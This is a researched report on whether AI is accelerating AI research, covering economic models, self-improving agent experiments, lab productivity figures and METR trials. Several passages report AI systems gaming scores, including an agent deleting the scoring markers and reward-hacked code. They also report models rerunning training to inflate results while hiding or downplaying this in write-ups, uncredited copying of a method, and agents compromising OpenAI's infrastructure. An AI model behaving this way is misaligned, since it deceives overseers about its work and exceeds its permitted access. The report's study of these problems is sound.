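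The 9 per cent is also an average, so the recent figure could be higher. If AI gave no benefit over the first eight points and the whole fourfold gain came over the last eight, the recent gain was 19 per cent a point, which is already above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is increasing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

They also suggest estimating the gain without a survey, by multiplying the share of research spending that goes on running AI models by the value of a more capable model relative to more copies of the old one. They put that relative value at 0.15 to 0.3, based on two older studies of different tasks. At those values, a laboratory would reach the threshold only if running AI took at least half of its research spending. No public figures exist for that share.

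### Efficiency as the likelier bottleneck

Tadepalli objects to treating research as a single quantity, because enough copies of a weak researcher would then equal an outstanding one. Tadepalli's October 2026 model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. In this model, progress accelerates indefinitely only if the returns to both are above 1. People become the bottleneck on the remaining tasks if capability lags, and if efficiency lags, the same chips have to cover more tasks and the machine workforce doesn't grow fast enough.

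The return for efficiency is estimated at 1.07, with a 95 per cent range of 0.45 to 2.52. The estimate is based on growth of about 2.5-fold a year in efficiency and about 2.4-fold in staff.

Tadepalli estimates the return for capability at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. The calculation starts from the growth of METR's time horizons since 2023 and attributes 46 per cent of it to software. The lengths of METR's tasks suggest that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. The 60 per cent figure is weak because it rests on only 15 tasks longer than four hours.

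Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. In 49 per cent of them, both returns were above 1, and in 80 per cent, efficiency had the lower return. Tadepalli warns against treating the 49 per cent as the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The finding about efficiency is more robust because it doesn't depend on whether either return is above 1.

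The model leaves out chips for experiments, so it can't be used to judge whether they would be a tighter limit than efficiency. The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four very different estimates. Half the weight goes to the falling cost of running models at a fixed score, and a sixth to the part of Gundlach and colleagues' gains that doesn't depend on scale. If only the gains that don't depend on scale continued once training compute stopped growing, the return would be about 0.1.

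### Measurements that would narrow the range

Efficiency is the most useful input to measure first. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing its true growth rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together. Laboratories could help by publishing the training compute of models released since 2024. They could also test new algorithms at several scales to find out which gains need more chips.

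Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to report their yearly research spending, divided between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. Economists could use the spending figures to calculate the growth of research effort directly instead of inferring it from headcounts. Chan and colleagues argue that governments should consider requiring such reports, because most of the evidence exists only inside the companies.

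More data from the past can't fully separate the effects of researchers and chips, since laboratories increased both at once. Ho and Whitfill therefore argue for experiments. A laboratory could randomly give some teams more researchers, others more chips and others both, then compare their progress. If extra researchers helped only the teams that also received chips, σ would be low. Such a trial would be expensive, but using AI agents as the extra researchers would make it cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues' cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips or both. Few managers have seen their staff double while their chips stayed the same, so many of the answers would be guesses.

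## Experiments with programs that rewrite themselves

Estimates of the return to research come from laboratories where people chose which improvements to keep. Experiments with programs that choose their own improvements are more direct evidence about the second path, though on a much smaller scale. A higher test score in one of these experiments shows that the program got better at its task, but self-sustaining acceleration requires it to get better at making the next improvement.

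### From EURISKO to the Gödel machine

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote EURISKO at Stanford University around 1981. The program explored a subject with heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "look at extreme cases". It stored its heuristics in the same form as the ideas it was exploring, so one heuristic could alter another or create a new one. Lenat chose the subject, supplied the first heuristics and reviewed the results.

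EURISKO's best-known success was designing fleets for the war game *Traveller*. Lenat won the national tournament with them in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers changed the rules. He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the first win, because he had weeded out poor designs between overnight runs. EURISKO also produced a heuristic that earned a high rating by adding its own name to the list of creators of other successful discoveries. The program never entered a lasting cycle of self-improvement, and in 1984 Lenat turned to Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand.

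In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine that would change itself only after proving that the change was useful. The machine in *Gödel Machines* starts with a program that contains axioms describing its hardware, its own code and its surroundings, plus a formula for its goal, such as total future reward. Part of the program searches for proofs. When it proves that making a particular rewrite now would serve the goal better than searching further, the machine makes the rewrite, which can replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

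People fix the goal and the first axioms, and the program can rewrite everything else. The design also favors rewrites that speed up later improvements, because these raise future reward. But almost no useful change to a modern AI system comes with a proof that it will raise future reward. A new testing tool may help one coding agent and hinder another, depending on how developers trained the underlying model. Better theorem provers would not remove this difficulty, because nobody has axioms that can be used to derive how a trained network will behave on unfamiliar work.

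### Testing in place of proof

Newer systems test a change instead of proving that it helps. A program proposes a change, runs the changed version, scores it, keeps or discards it, and repeats from what it kept. Testing is far easier than finding a proof, but a lucky score can make a useless change look like an improvement.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculated how often a program would appear to improve if none of its changes made any difference. Suppose it scores its original version and then 99 worthless changes, keeping each change that beats the best score so far. If the scoring errors are random and independent, the second score has a 1/2 chance of being the best yet, the third a 1/3 chance, and so on down to 1/100. These chances add up to 4.2, so the program would record about four improvements without having made any. Real errors are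 often correlated, which changes this number. The only good protection is to test the final version on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

The Google DeepMind system AlphaEvolve (2025) applies the loop to programs other than itself. Users supply a problem description, a starting program and an evaluator that scores each attempt. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that a language model then varies the better programs in a growing collection, and the evaluator's scores determine which programs are kept. AlphaEvolve can rewrite the code its users give it, but not the goal, the evaluator or its own search procedure.

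Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made an important operation in training Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut their training time by 1 per cent. Gemini models propose AlphaEvolve's changes, so this saving feeds back into the system that found it. The feedback is weak, since doubling training speed would take about 70 successive savings of 1 per cent, and Google DeepMind said each round takes months.

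People also do much of the setup for the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve is therefore good evidence that automated search can improve AI infrastructure, but it is not a self-improving system.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

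An AI agent consists of a language model and the surrounding code, often called a harness, which handles instructions, tools, memory and the order of work. Most self-improvement experiments start with the harness because changing it is much cheaper than training a new model.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a simple coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studies records of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Agents can change their tools, instructions and way of working, but not the underlying model, the tests, the archive or the rule for picking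 parents.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a sample of problems from SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, up from 20 per cent. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had learned to view parts of a file instead of the whole, to attempt a problem several times, and to have a model pick the best attempt. These changes also raised the score of a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19 to 59.5 per cent. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000.

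Keeping weaker agents helped the search. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their parents, but a later descendant outscored every earlier agent. A search that always continued from the latest version did worse, because one bad change made later improvements harder.

In a comparison run, the original agent made all the changes, and gains came early and then quickly tapered off. This suggests that better coding agents also made better changes to themselves. But the agents being changed soon differed between the two runs, so the later improvers may have started from code that was easier to improve.

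*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that searches more directly for agents that are good at making improvements. It judges an agent by its descendants' performance as well as its own, so an agent with ordinary coding ability can still rank highly if it produces excellent descendants.

### Eight days of unattended research

AIDE², from the company Weco AI, applies the loop to an agent that does AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model, within a fixed dollar budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code and keeps the new version if it scores higher on data the research agent never sees. The outer loop could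 change how the research agent searched, remembered and chose between solutions, but not the tasks, budgets, models or rule for accepting changes, which people set.

One run lasted eight days without human help. The system proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised the average grade from 0.703 to 0.778. The number of retained changes is weak evidence, because about four would be expected by chance under Chen and colleagues' assumptions, and two further runs kept four and two. The results on benchmarks that played no part in the selection are much better evidence:

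| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Weco's human-designed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench: programming-contest problems (score) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench: machine-learning contests (average percentile) | 67.8 | 72.2 | 70.8 |
| FML-Bench: research code (average improvement, per cent) | 15.0 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| WeatherBench 2: weather forecasting (gain in skill) | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.40 |

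The final agent clearly beat the starting agent. Its lead over Weco's own agent, which took two years to develop, was large in programming contests and weather forecasting but within the margin of error on the other two tests. The weather result comes from a single task. Much of the improvement came from more varied searching and from replacing the full history of past attempts with a short summary, which made some prompts about 50 times smaller.

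Weco's human-designed agent did all the rewriting during the run, so the two years of human work also count toward AIDE²'s development. Comparing them with the eight days of machine work would therefore be misleading. Because the improved agents did none of the rewriting, the run also didn't test whether an improved agent is better at improving agents.

Srikanth and colleagues tested that separately, in what they call an ignition test. They took the best agent from the first 50 steps and had it rewrite a copy of itself in three runs of 50 steps. In three other runs, the human-designed agent rewrote the same starting agent. The average final grade was 0.780 with the self-improved agent doing the rewriting and 0.782 with the human-designed one. The self-improved agent seemed to reach that level sooner, in about 20 steps instead of 40, but three runs each were too few to establish a difference.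 They called the result inconclusive and found further runs prohibitively expensive.

### A model that edits its own weights

A better harness can't supply everything a model lacks, so some researchers have tried letting models change their own weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to its weights and its marked answers to practice math problems. The model could write code to change most of its weights, and could test itself up to 20 times in a session. It couldn't use ordinary training, in which an algorithm calculates the adjustments. People set the problems, the marking, the limits on testing and the maximum length of each answer.

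Many of the model's wrong answers were unfinished because it repeated itself until it reached the length limit. In the main series of eight sessions, it submitted three edits and withdrew the rest. The best edit added 0.5 to one type of setting in many of the model's layers. Accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent, and fewer answers reached the length limit. The sessions that produced the largest gains each took a few hours on a single chip, far less than a training run would need.

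The model also repaired a copy of itself after the researchers overwrote part of one layer with random numbers. The damaged copy solved none of the test problems and the repaired one solved 33 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent for the original. Smaller models in the same family failed at both tasks. One with 9 billion weights damaged itself, and its score fell from 47.5 per cent to zero.

Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy rose with each submitted edit, but every session began with the original weights, so the edits didn't build on one another. Three independent edits would appear in ascending order of accuracy one time in six by chance. The experiment shows that a model can diagnose and reduce one of its own faults, but not whether the edited model would be better at making the next edit, which Fan and colleagues leave to future work.

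Several proposed scales rank systems by how much of their own development they control. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese overview whose title means "recursive self-improvement", uses five levels:

- Level 0: people do the research, with some help from AI.
- Level 1: AI writes code, analyses data and suggests improvements.
- Level 2: an agent changes its own tools, memory and way of working, and keeps what helps.
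- Level 3: a model takes part in changing its own weights, training or way of learning.
- Level 4: a system keeps improving both its abilities and its capacity to improve them.

Huxiu places most current work at Level 2, with some evidence for Level 3. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes another scale, from a September 2026 paper by researchers in China. It has five levels, the first of which is largely human-led development. Such scales help sort experiments, but a higher level doesn't mean a larger gain. The weight-editing model gained 6.6 points at Level 3, while the Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score at Level 2.

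### Testing the improver

To find out whether an improver has got better, researchers need to give the old and new improvers the same starting system and budget, then compare the results. Chen and colleagues call this a swap test. Suppose any improver can add 0.1 to system A's score and 0.8 to system B's. If the old improver works on A and the new one on B, the new one looks eight times as good even though the two are equally good.

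Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claimed to have produced a better improver, but only four of the 26 compared an earlier improver with a later one, giving both the same starting point and budget. The later improver did better in three of the four, and the fourth had mixed results.

MetaRSI is one of the successful cases. The original improver and an updated version each worked on a separate copy of the same system. The updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. This is evidence that the updated improver is better, but it covers only one update. Acceleration would require such gains to continue and to be large enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding improvements.

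Many studies also lack more basic checks. Chen and colleagues found that 60 per cent tested the final system on tasks not used to select it, and only 22 per cent checked the results of two or more complete runs. An AI assistant did most of the first reading of the studies and probably overcounted these checks. In a random sample that people checked, 45 per cent of the studies had tested the final system on separate tasks.

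*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, September 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones. It also finds that existing studies do not establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. The swap tests support both findings, since a few improvers have become better but nobody has shown a long series of growing gains.

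### Learning to please the scorer

A system that keeps whatever raises its score may learn to exploit the test, which researchers now call reward hacking. EURISKO's self-crediting heuristic was an early case. In a Darwin Gödel Machine experiment meant to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect such claims.

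Scores can also diverge from actual accuracy when a model assigns them. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model judged its own answers and accepted more and more of them, while accuracy on a hidden check did not rise. New test questions don't solve this problem if the final judge makes the same mistakes as the judge that guided the changes.

Hidden tests reduce the danger. In Weco's runs, about a quarter of the working rewrites that the system rejected had beaten the current agent on the visible score but not on the hidden one. Srikanth and colleagues measured reward hacking directly by asking agents to speed up small pieces of code that run on AI chips. They counted a result as hacking if the code looked faster in isolation but lost more than half its advantage, or crashed, inside a real training program. The rate fell from 55 per cent for the starting agent to 32 per cent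 for the final one, although nobody had selected for this. Self-improvement therefore doesn't always make reward hacking worse.

### The cost of checking changes

An agent can propose a change quickly, but testing it can require running a new agent on dozens of tasks. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) measured this overhead for several methods on 194 programming and computer tasks, using two models. For the three most elaborate methods, testing took between 75 and 94 per cent of the tokens used for self-improvement.

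A very simple alternative matched or beat all three of those methods in accuracy, with about two-thirds fewer tokens in total. The model kept a short page of notes on its failures and revised it after every few tasks. Compared with an agent that didn't improve itself, this added 4.7 percentage points of accuracy and used 3.6 per cent more tokens.

Self-improvement that uses many tokens can still save tokens overall if the improved system does enough work. In one comparison, Meta-Harness, one of the elaborate methods, used 184 million tokens on 89 tasks, while the agent with notes used 214 million. Meta-Harness had also used 578 million tokens to improve itself. At a saving of 30 million tokens per 89 tasks, it would need about 1,700 similar tasks to offset them. A company with millions of similar tasks might find this worthwhile, but the 194 tasks in the experiment were far too few.

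Skipping some of the tests also saves time. Huxiu reports that ELITE, a coding agent from November 2026, combines useful parts of several proposed versions by reading their code, without testing each version on tasks. Its score on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro rose from 60 to 85.6 per cent. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7 per cent in the same comparison but took almost nine times as long.

### Why gains level off

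In their paper on introspection in language models, Zhang and colleagues find that current self-improvement consistently levels off, sometimes after only a few rounds. One cause is poor feedback. Models that revise their reasoning without an outside check often fail to find their mistakes, and sometimes make correct answers worse. Another cause is that models train on their own output, which can make the data less varied with each generation until the model loses abilities.

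The parts that people hold fixed also limit how much a system can improve itself. A harness can help a model use its abilities more fully, but it helps less when the model already uses them well. With the AI model Claude Fable 5, the difference between AIDE²'s final and starting agents on machine-learning contests was within the margin of error, although the final agent still did better on programming contests. Letting a system retrain its own model might remove this limit, but every trial would cost far more.

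A fixed test can also make progress appear to slow while the improver is still getting better. An agent that rises from 20 to 50 per cent can gain another 30 points at most once, and the remaining problems are usually harder. When scores level off, researchers need swap tests on new, harder tasks to tell whether the improver is weakening or the test has become too easy.

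## How much AI research AI systems now do

AI already does a large part of the ordinary research at the leading laboratories, on a far bigger scale than in the experiments with self-rewriting programs. People there still decide which changes go into the next model. Most figures on how the work is divided come from the companies, which choose what to count and publish, and can raise money more easily when progress looks fast. Outsiders have run smaller tests, with less impressive results.

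### What Anthropic reported in June 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The count is conservative, because software also generates some of the remaining code automatically. But the share of code AI writes is a poor measure of productivity. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in October 2025 that even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

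The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines ignores quality. An engineer who solves a problem in 50 lines instead of 400 would look less productive by this measure. Many staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though some disagreed.

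Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic probably wouldn't have assigned anyone to the job for that long, so the fixes were useful but didn't save the company four years of work.

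In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have done anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower, because respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

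Outsiders are more doubtful. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that the gain is much smaller than fourfold, and that better measurements of productivity inside the companies could settle part of the disagreement about how soon very capable AI will arrive.

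Anthropic also asks each new model to make the same program, which trains a small AI model, run as fast as possible while still passing its checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Using the same task makes the comparison between models fair, but Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting program is. When METR tried agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, where contestants had been improving the program for almost two years, the best agent made training only about 1.5 per cent faster. It used a different model, but most of the gap is probably because the speedrun program had little inefficiency left to remove.

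The last measure concerns judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher took a direction that turned out to be a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, as better 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent.

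This selection favours the models, because the researcher chose badly in every case. Anthropic therefore repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If researchers chose badly half the time, a model that scored 64 per cent on the bad choices and 20 per cent on the good ones would beat the researcher 42 per cent of the time overall. Nobody knows the real proportions, so the test is better for showing improvement from one model to the next than for comparing models with people.

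### A research project for $18,000

The same report describes an experiment in which Claude agents ran an open-ended AI safety project from start to finish. The agents studied whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

Anthropic scored each method by how much of a performance gap it closed:

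gap closed = (score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the weak supervisor's own score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, a method that closed 23 per cent of the gap would score 64.6, and one that closed 97 per cent would score 79.4.

Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents, which proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings, closed 97 per cent after 800 hours of combined work. They used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 per agent-hour. Two people working 40 hours each would cost $12,000 at the $150 an hour that METR used for the speedrun, before paying for their experiments. The agents were probably not much cheaper in total, but they closed far more of the gap for the money, and people can't easily fit ten times as many working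 hours into a short project.

The winning method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. It may suit only small models or this scoring rule, which would make the 97 per cent much less useful than it sounds. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, but the agents designed every experiment themselves, which goes well beyond writing code on request.

### Later figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

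In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday, roughly equivalent to one agent running around the clock for each person at work. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the total human working time. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000.

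OpenAI's 3.1 figure measures agents' running time, although Kahn (2026) described it as days of research output in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Eight hours of running time counts as a full workday even if the agent's approach fails or it spends most of that time watching a training run. OpenAI also uses "researcher" for everyone in its research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

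According to OpenAI's breakdown of the work, agents were producing more of every kind of research work in August than in January, with large increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of their output. They also needed at least one human intervention in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an automated classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded and left out those whose outcome was uncertain.

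Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, also from September, proposes that laboratories report how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their compute. According to Anthropic's own first figures, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That figure is for August and was below 1 per cent in February (IT之家, 2026, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*). Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

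To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its July work records, internal messages and documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. This method covers much more of the work than counting code does, but Claude is rating its own contribution, so any tendency to overrate AI would raise the whole index.

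The share of tasks that Claude leads also doesn't directly measure how much faster the work gets done. If the 26 per cent of tasks that Claude leads took no human time, and everything else took as long as before, the same staff could do 1.35 times as much work (1 ÷ 0.74). Any further gain would have to come from the tasks that people and Claude do together.

Google reports that AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. This is a measured saving in the cost of building a model, so it is closer to a measure of progress than lines of code or agent-hours are. But it covers only AlphaEvolve's contribution and leaves out whatever else Google's researchers do with AI.

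### A test against a published discovery

InnovationEval, a test by Epoch AI, measures whether AI can make a discovery comparable to one that human researchers have published. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. Owen and Bye chose a recent paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Two models that had never seen the paper, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had to invent a technique that beat the same strong baseline. Each model had no internet access and 3,000 GPU-hours (hours on a single AI chip), which would cost $9,000 at $3 an hour.

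Neither model found anything comparable. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain over the baseline, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and excluded gains that broke the rules of the task, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Even that seems to have come from existing methods Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all.

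Both models presented their results as better than they were. Each repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score, and their records show they recognised this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol left them out. Neither write-up properly credited earlier work. A research manager who relied on such write-ups would adopt useless methods, so an expert has to check each one, which adds to the cost per accepted result.

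Newer models did no better than the SDPO paper even when they knew its method. The paper was probably in the training data of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and both showed signs of having memorised its details. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding the method, without mentioning its source. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 fell short too, even though Owen and Bye gave it the text of the paper. The models therefore had trouble implementing a complicated idea, as well as thinking of one.

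InnovationEval sets a demanding standard, because researchers publish the ideas that worked and discard many that didn't. Most human teams starting from scratch with 3,000 GPU-hours would probably not match a successful paper either. Anthropic's agents had a similar budget but were compared with two people's first week of work, which is easier to match. This easier comparison and Owen and Bye's closer look at noise and copied methods probably explain part of the difference between 97 per cent and 15 per cent. Because InnovationEval used only one target paper, it is unclear how typical the result is. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, though they expect that models from a year earlier would have done much worse. The result is consistent with Epoch AI's November trial on its own work, in which no model met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

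### METR's trial with experienced programmers

The most careful measurement of how AI affects programmers' speed is now old. Between February and June 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), though the developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

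The developers overestimated their speed by a factor of roughly 1.4, and the same mistake could affect any similar survey. If Anthropic's staff were wrong by the same factor, their fourfold gain would be a little under threefold. But Anthropic's staff were using much better tools a year later, and their errors could easily be larger or smaller.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together did more than 800 tasks. This time, AI cut the original group's task times by an estimated 18 per cent, with an interval from a 38 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase. For the new group, the estimated cut was 4 per cent, with an interval from a 15 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

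METR considers the new data unreliable and thinks the true benefit was probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 per cent said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One said he avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. Time was also hard to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

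In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, the blogger TFD found some support for this explanation. TFD estimated that AI sped up work by 6 per cent overall, but by 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially, and by 25 per cent for the developer who benefited most. These gains are small next to a factor of four, but the trial took place before the models that Anthropic's staff were rating, and developers had kept many of the most suitable tasks out of it.

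METR is considering running shorter trials with higher pay, using fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI. Assigning developers this way would stop them from holding back tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find good programmers who will work without it, so a clean repeat of the 2025 trial may no longer be possible.

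### Why faster coding speeds up only part of the work

Suppose a research project takes ten days: one to choose the problem, four to write code, two to review it and three to wait for experiments. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the four days become half a day and the project takes 6.5 days, which is about 1.5 times as fast. Even instant coding would leave six days of other work, a limit that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If the eightfold speedup also produced enough extra code to double the review time, the project would take 8.5 days and most of the time saved would be lost.

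Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies this reasoning to Anthropic's figures, though some of his colleagues disagree with his modelling. If engineers spent half their time coding and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could at most double their output. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code, so at least one of those assumptions is wrong. They may be spending much less time on the other work for each line of code, perhaps because AI does some of that too. Or much of the new code may be code that nobody would have bothered to write before. We can't tell from the eightfold figure alone which explanation is correct, and only the first would mean a large gain in research.

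Review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, which reports that its staff can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. Claude now also reviews every proposed change. Anthropic ran this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its website. The reviewer saves staff time, but staff or customers would still have to find the remaining bugs. People check the agents' actions even less closely. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer review, and people read about 50 of them.

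Experiments take chips and time to run, no matter how quickly the code is written. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company's compute had also grown substantially since 2025, so the increase wasn't all due to agents. Researchers can avoid waiting by running several projects at once if they have enough chips. Safety problems can also interrupt the work. After discovering in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it uses for training and paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks.

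Choosing problems is the part of AI research that AI systems have taken over least. Anthropic argues that this may not slow progress much, because most advances come from scaling something up and fixing what breaks, while ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart. If choosing a direction takes 5 per cent of the work on a project and AI does the rest, one person could in principle direct 20 times as many projects. Progress would increase as much only if the extra projects were as worthwhile as the first. Anthropic's staff already have far more ideas and new tools than they can pursue, which suggests that selecting the good ones is becoming harder.

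Anthropic also argues that its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never learns to choose problems well. The evidence is stronger for acceleration than for compounding, which would require each new model to speed up research further.

### How much faster progress has become

If AI were greatly speeding up research, discoveries should be arriving faster. In August, METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for this in public records. It found that discoveries of security flaws had accelerated sharply and discoveries in mathematics somewhat, but it found no dramatic change in optimisations, such as faster versions of known programs. The mathematics finding is already out of date, because OpenAI published its hundreds of manuscripts two months later. Optimisations are closer to what an AI laboratory needs, but a laboratory has good reason to keep its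 best ones secret.

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining training compute, staffing, surveys, and test results for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times (Zinner, *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?*, 2026).

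METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, which would mean AI alone raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

Individual researchers can speed up by much more than a factor of two even if the whole research process only doubles in speed. If AI makes two-thirds of the process four times as fast and leaves the other third unchanged, the whole process becomes twice as fast.

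The estimate is uncertain even for the tasks it covers. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which are the ones AI improves at fastest. Readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help competitors.

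METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In earlier technical reports, Anthropic had attributed the faster progress to a one-time jump with Mythos Preview, and results for later models will show whether the pace is still rising. Even a further rise wouldn't establish that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because Anthropic has also been adding compute rapidly.

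## What experts and forecasters expect

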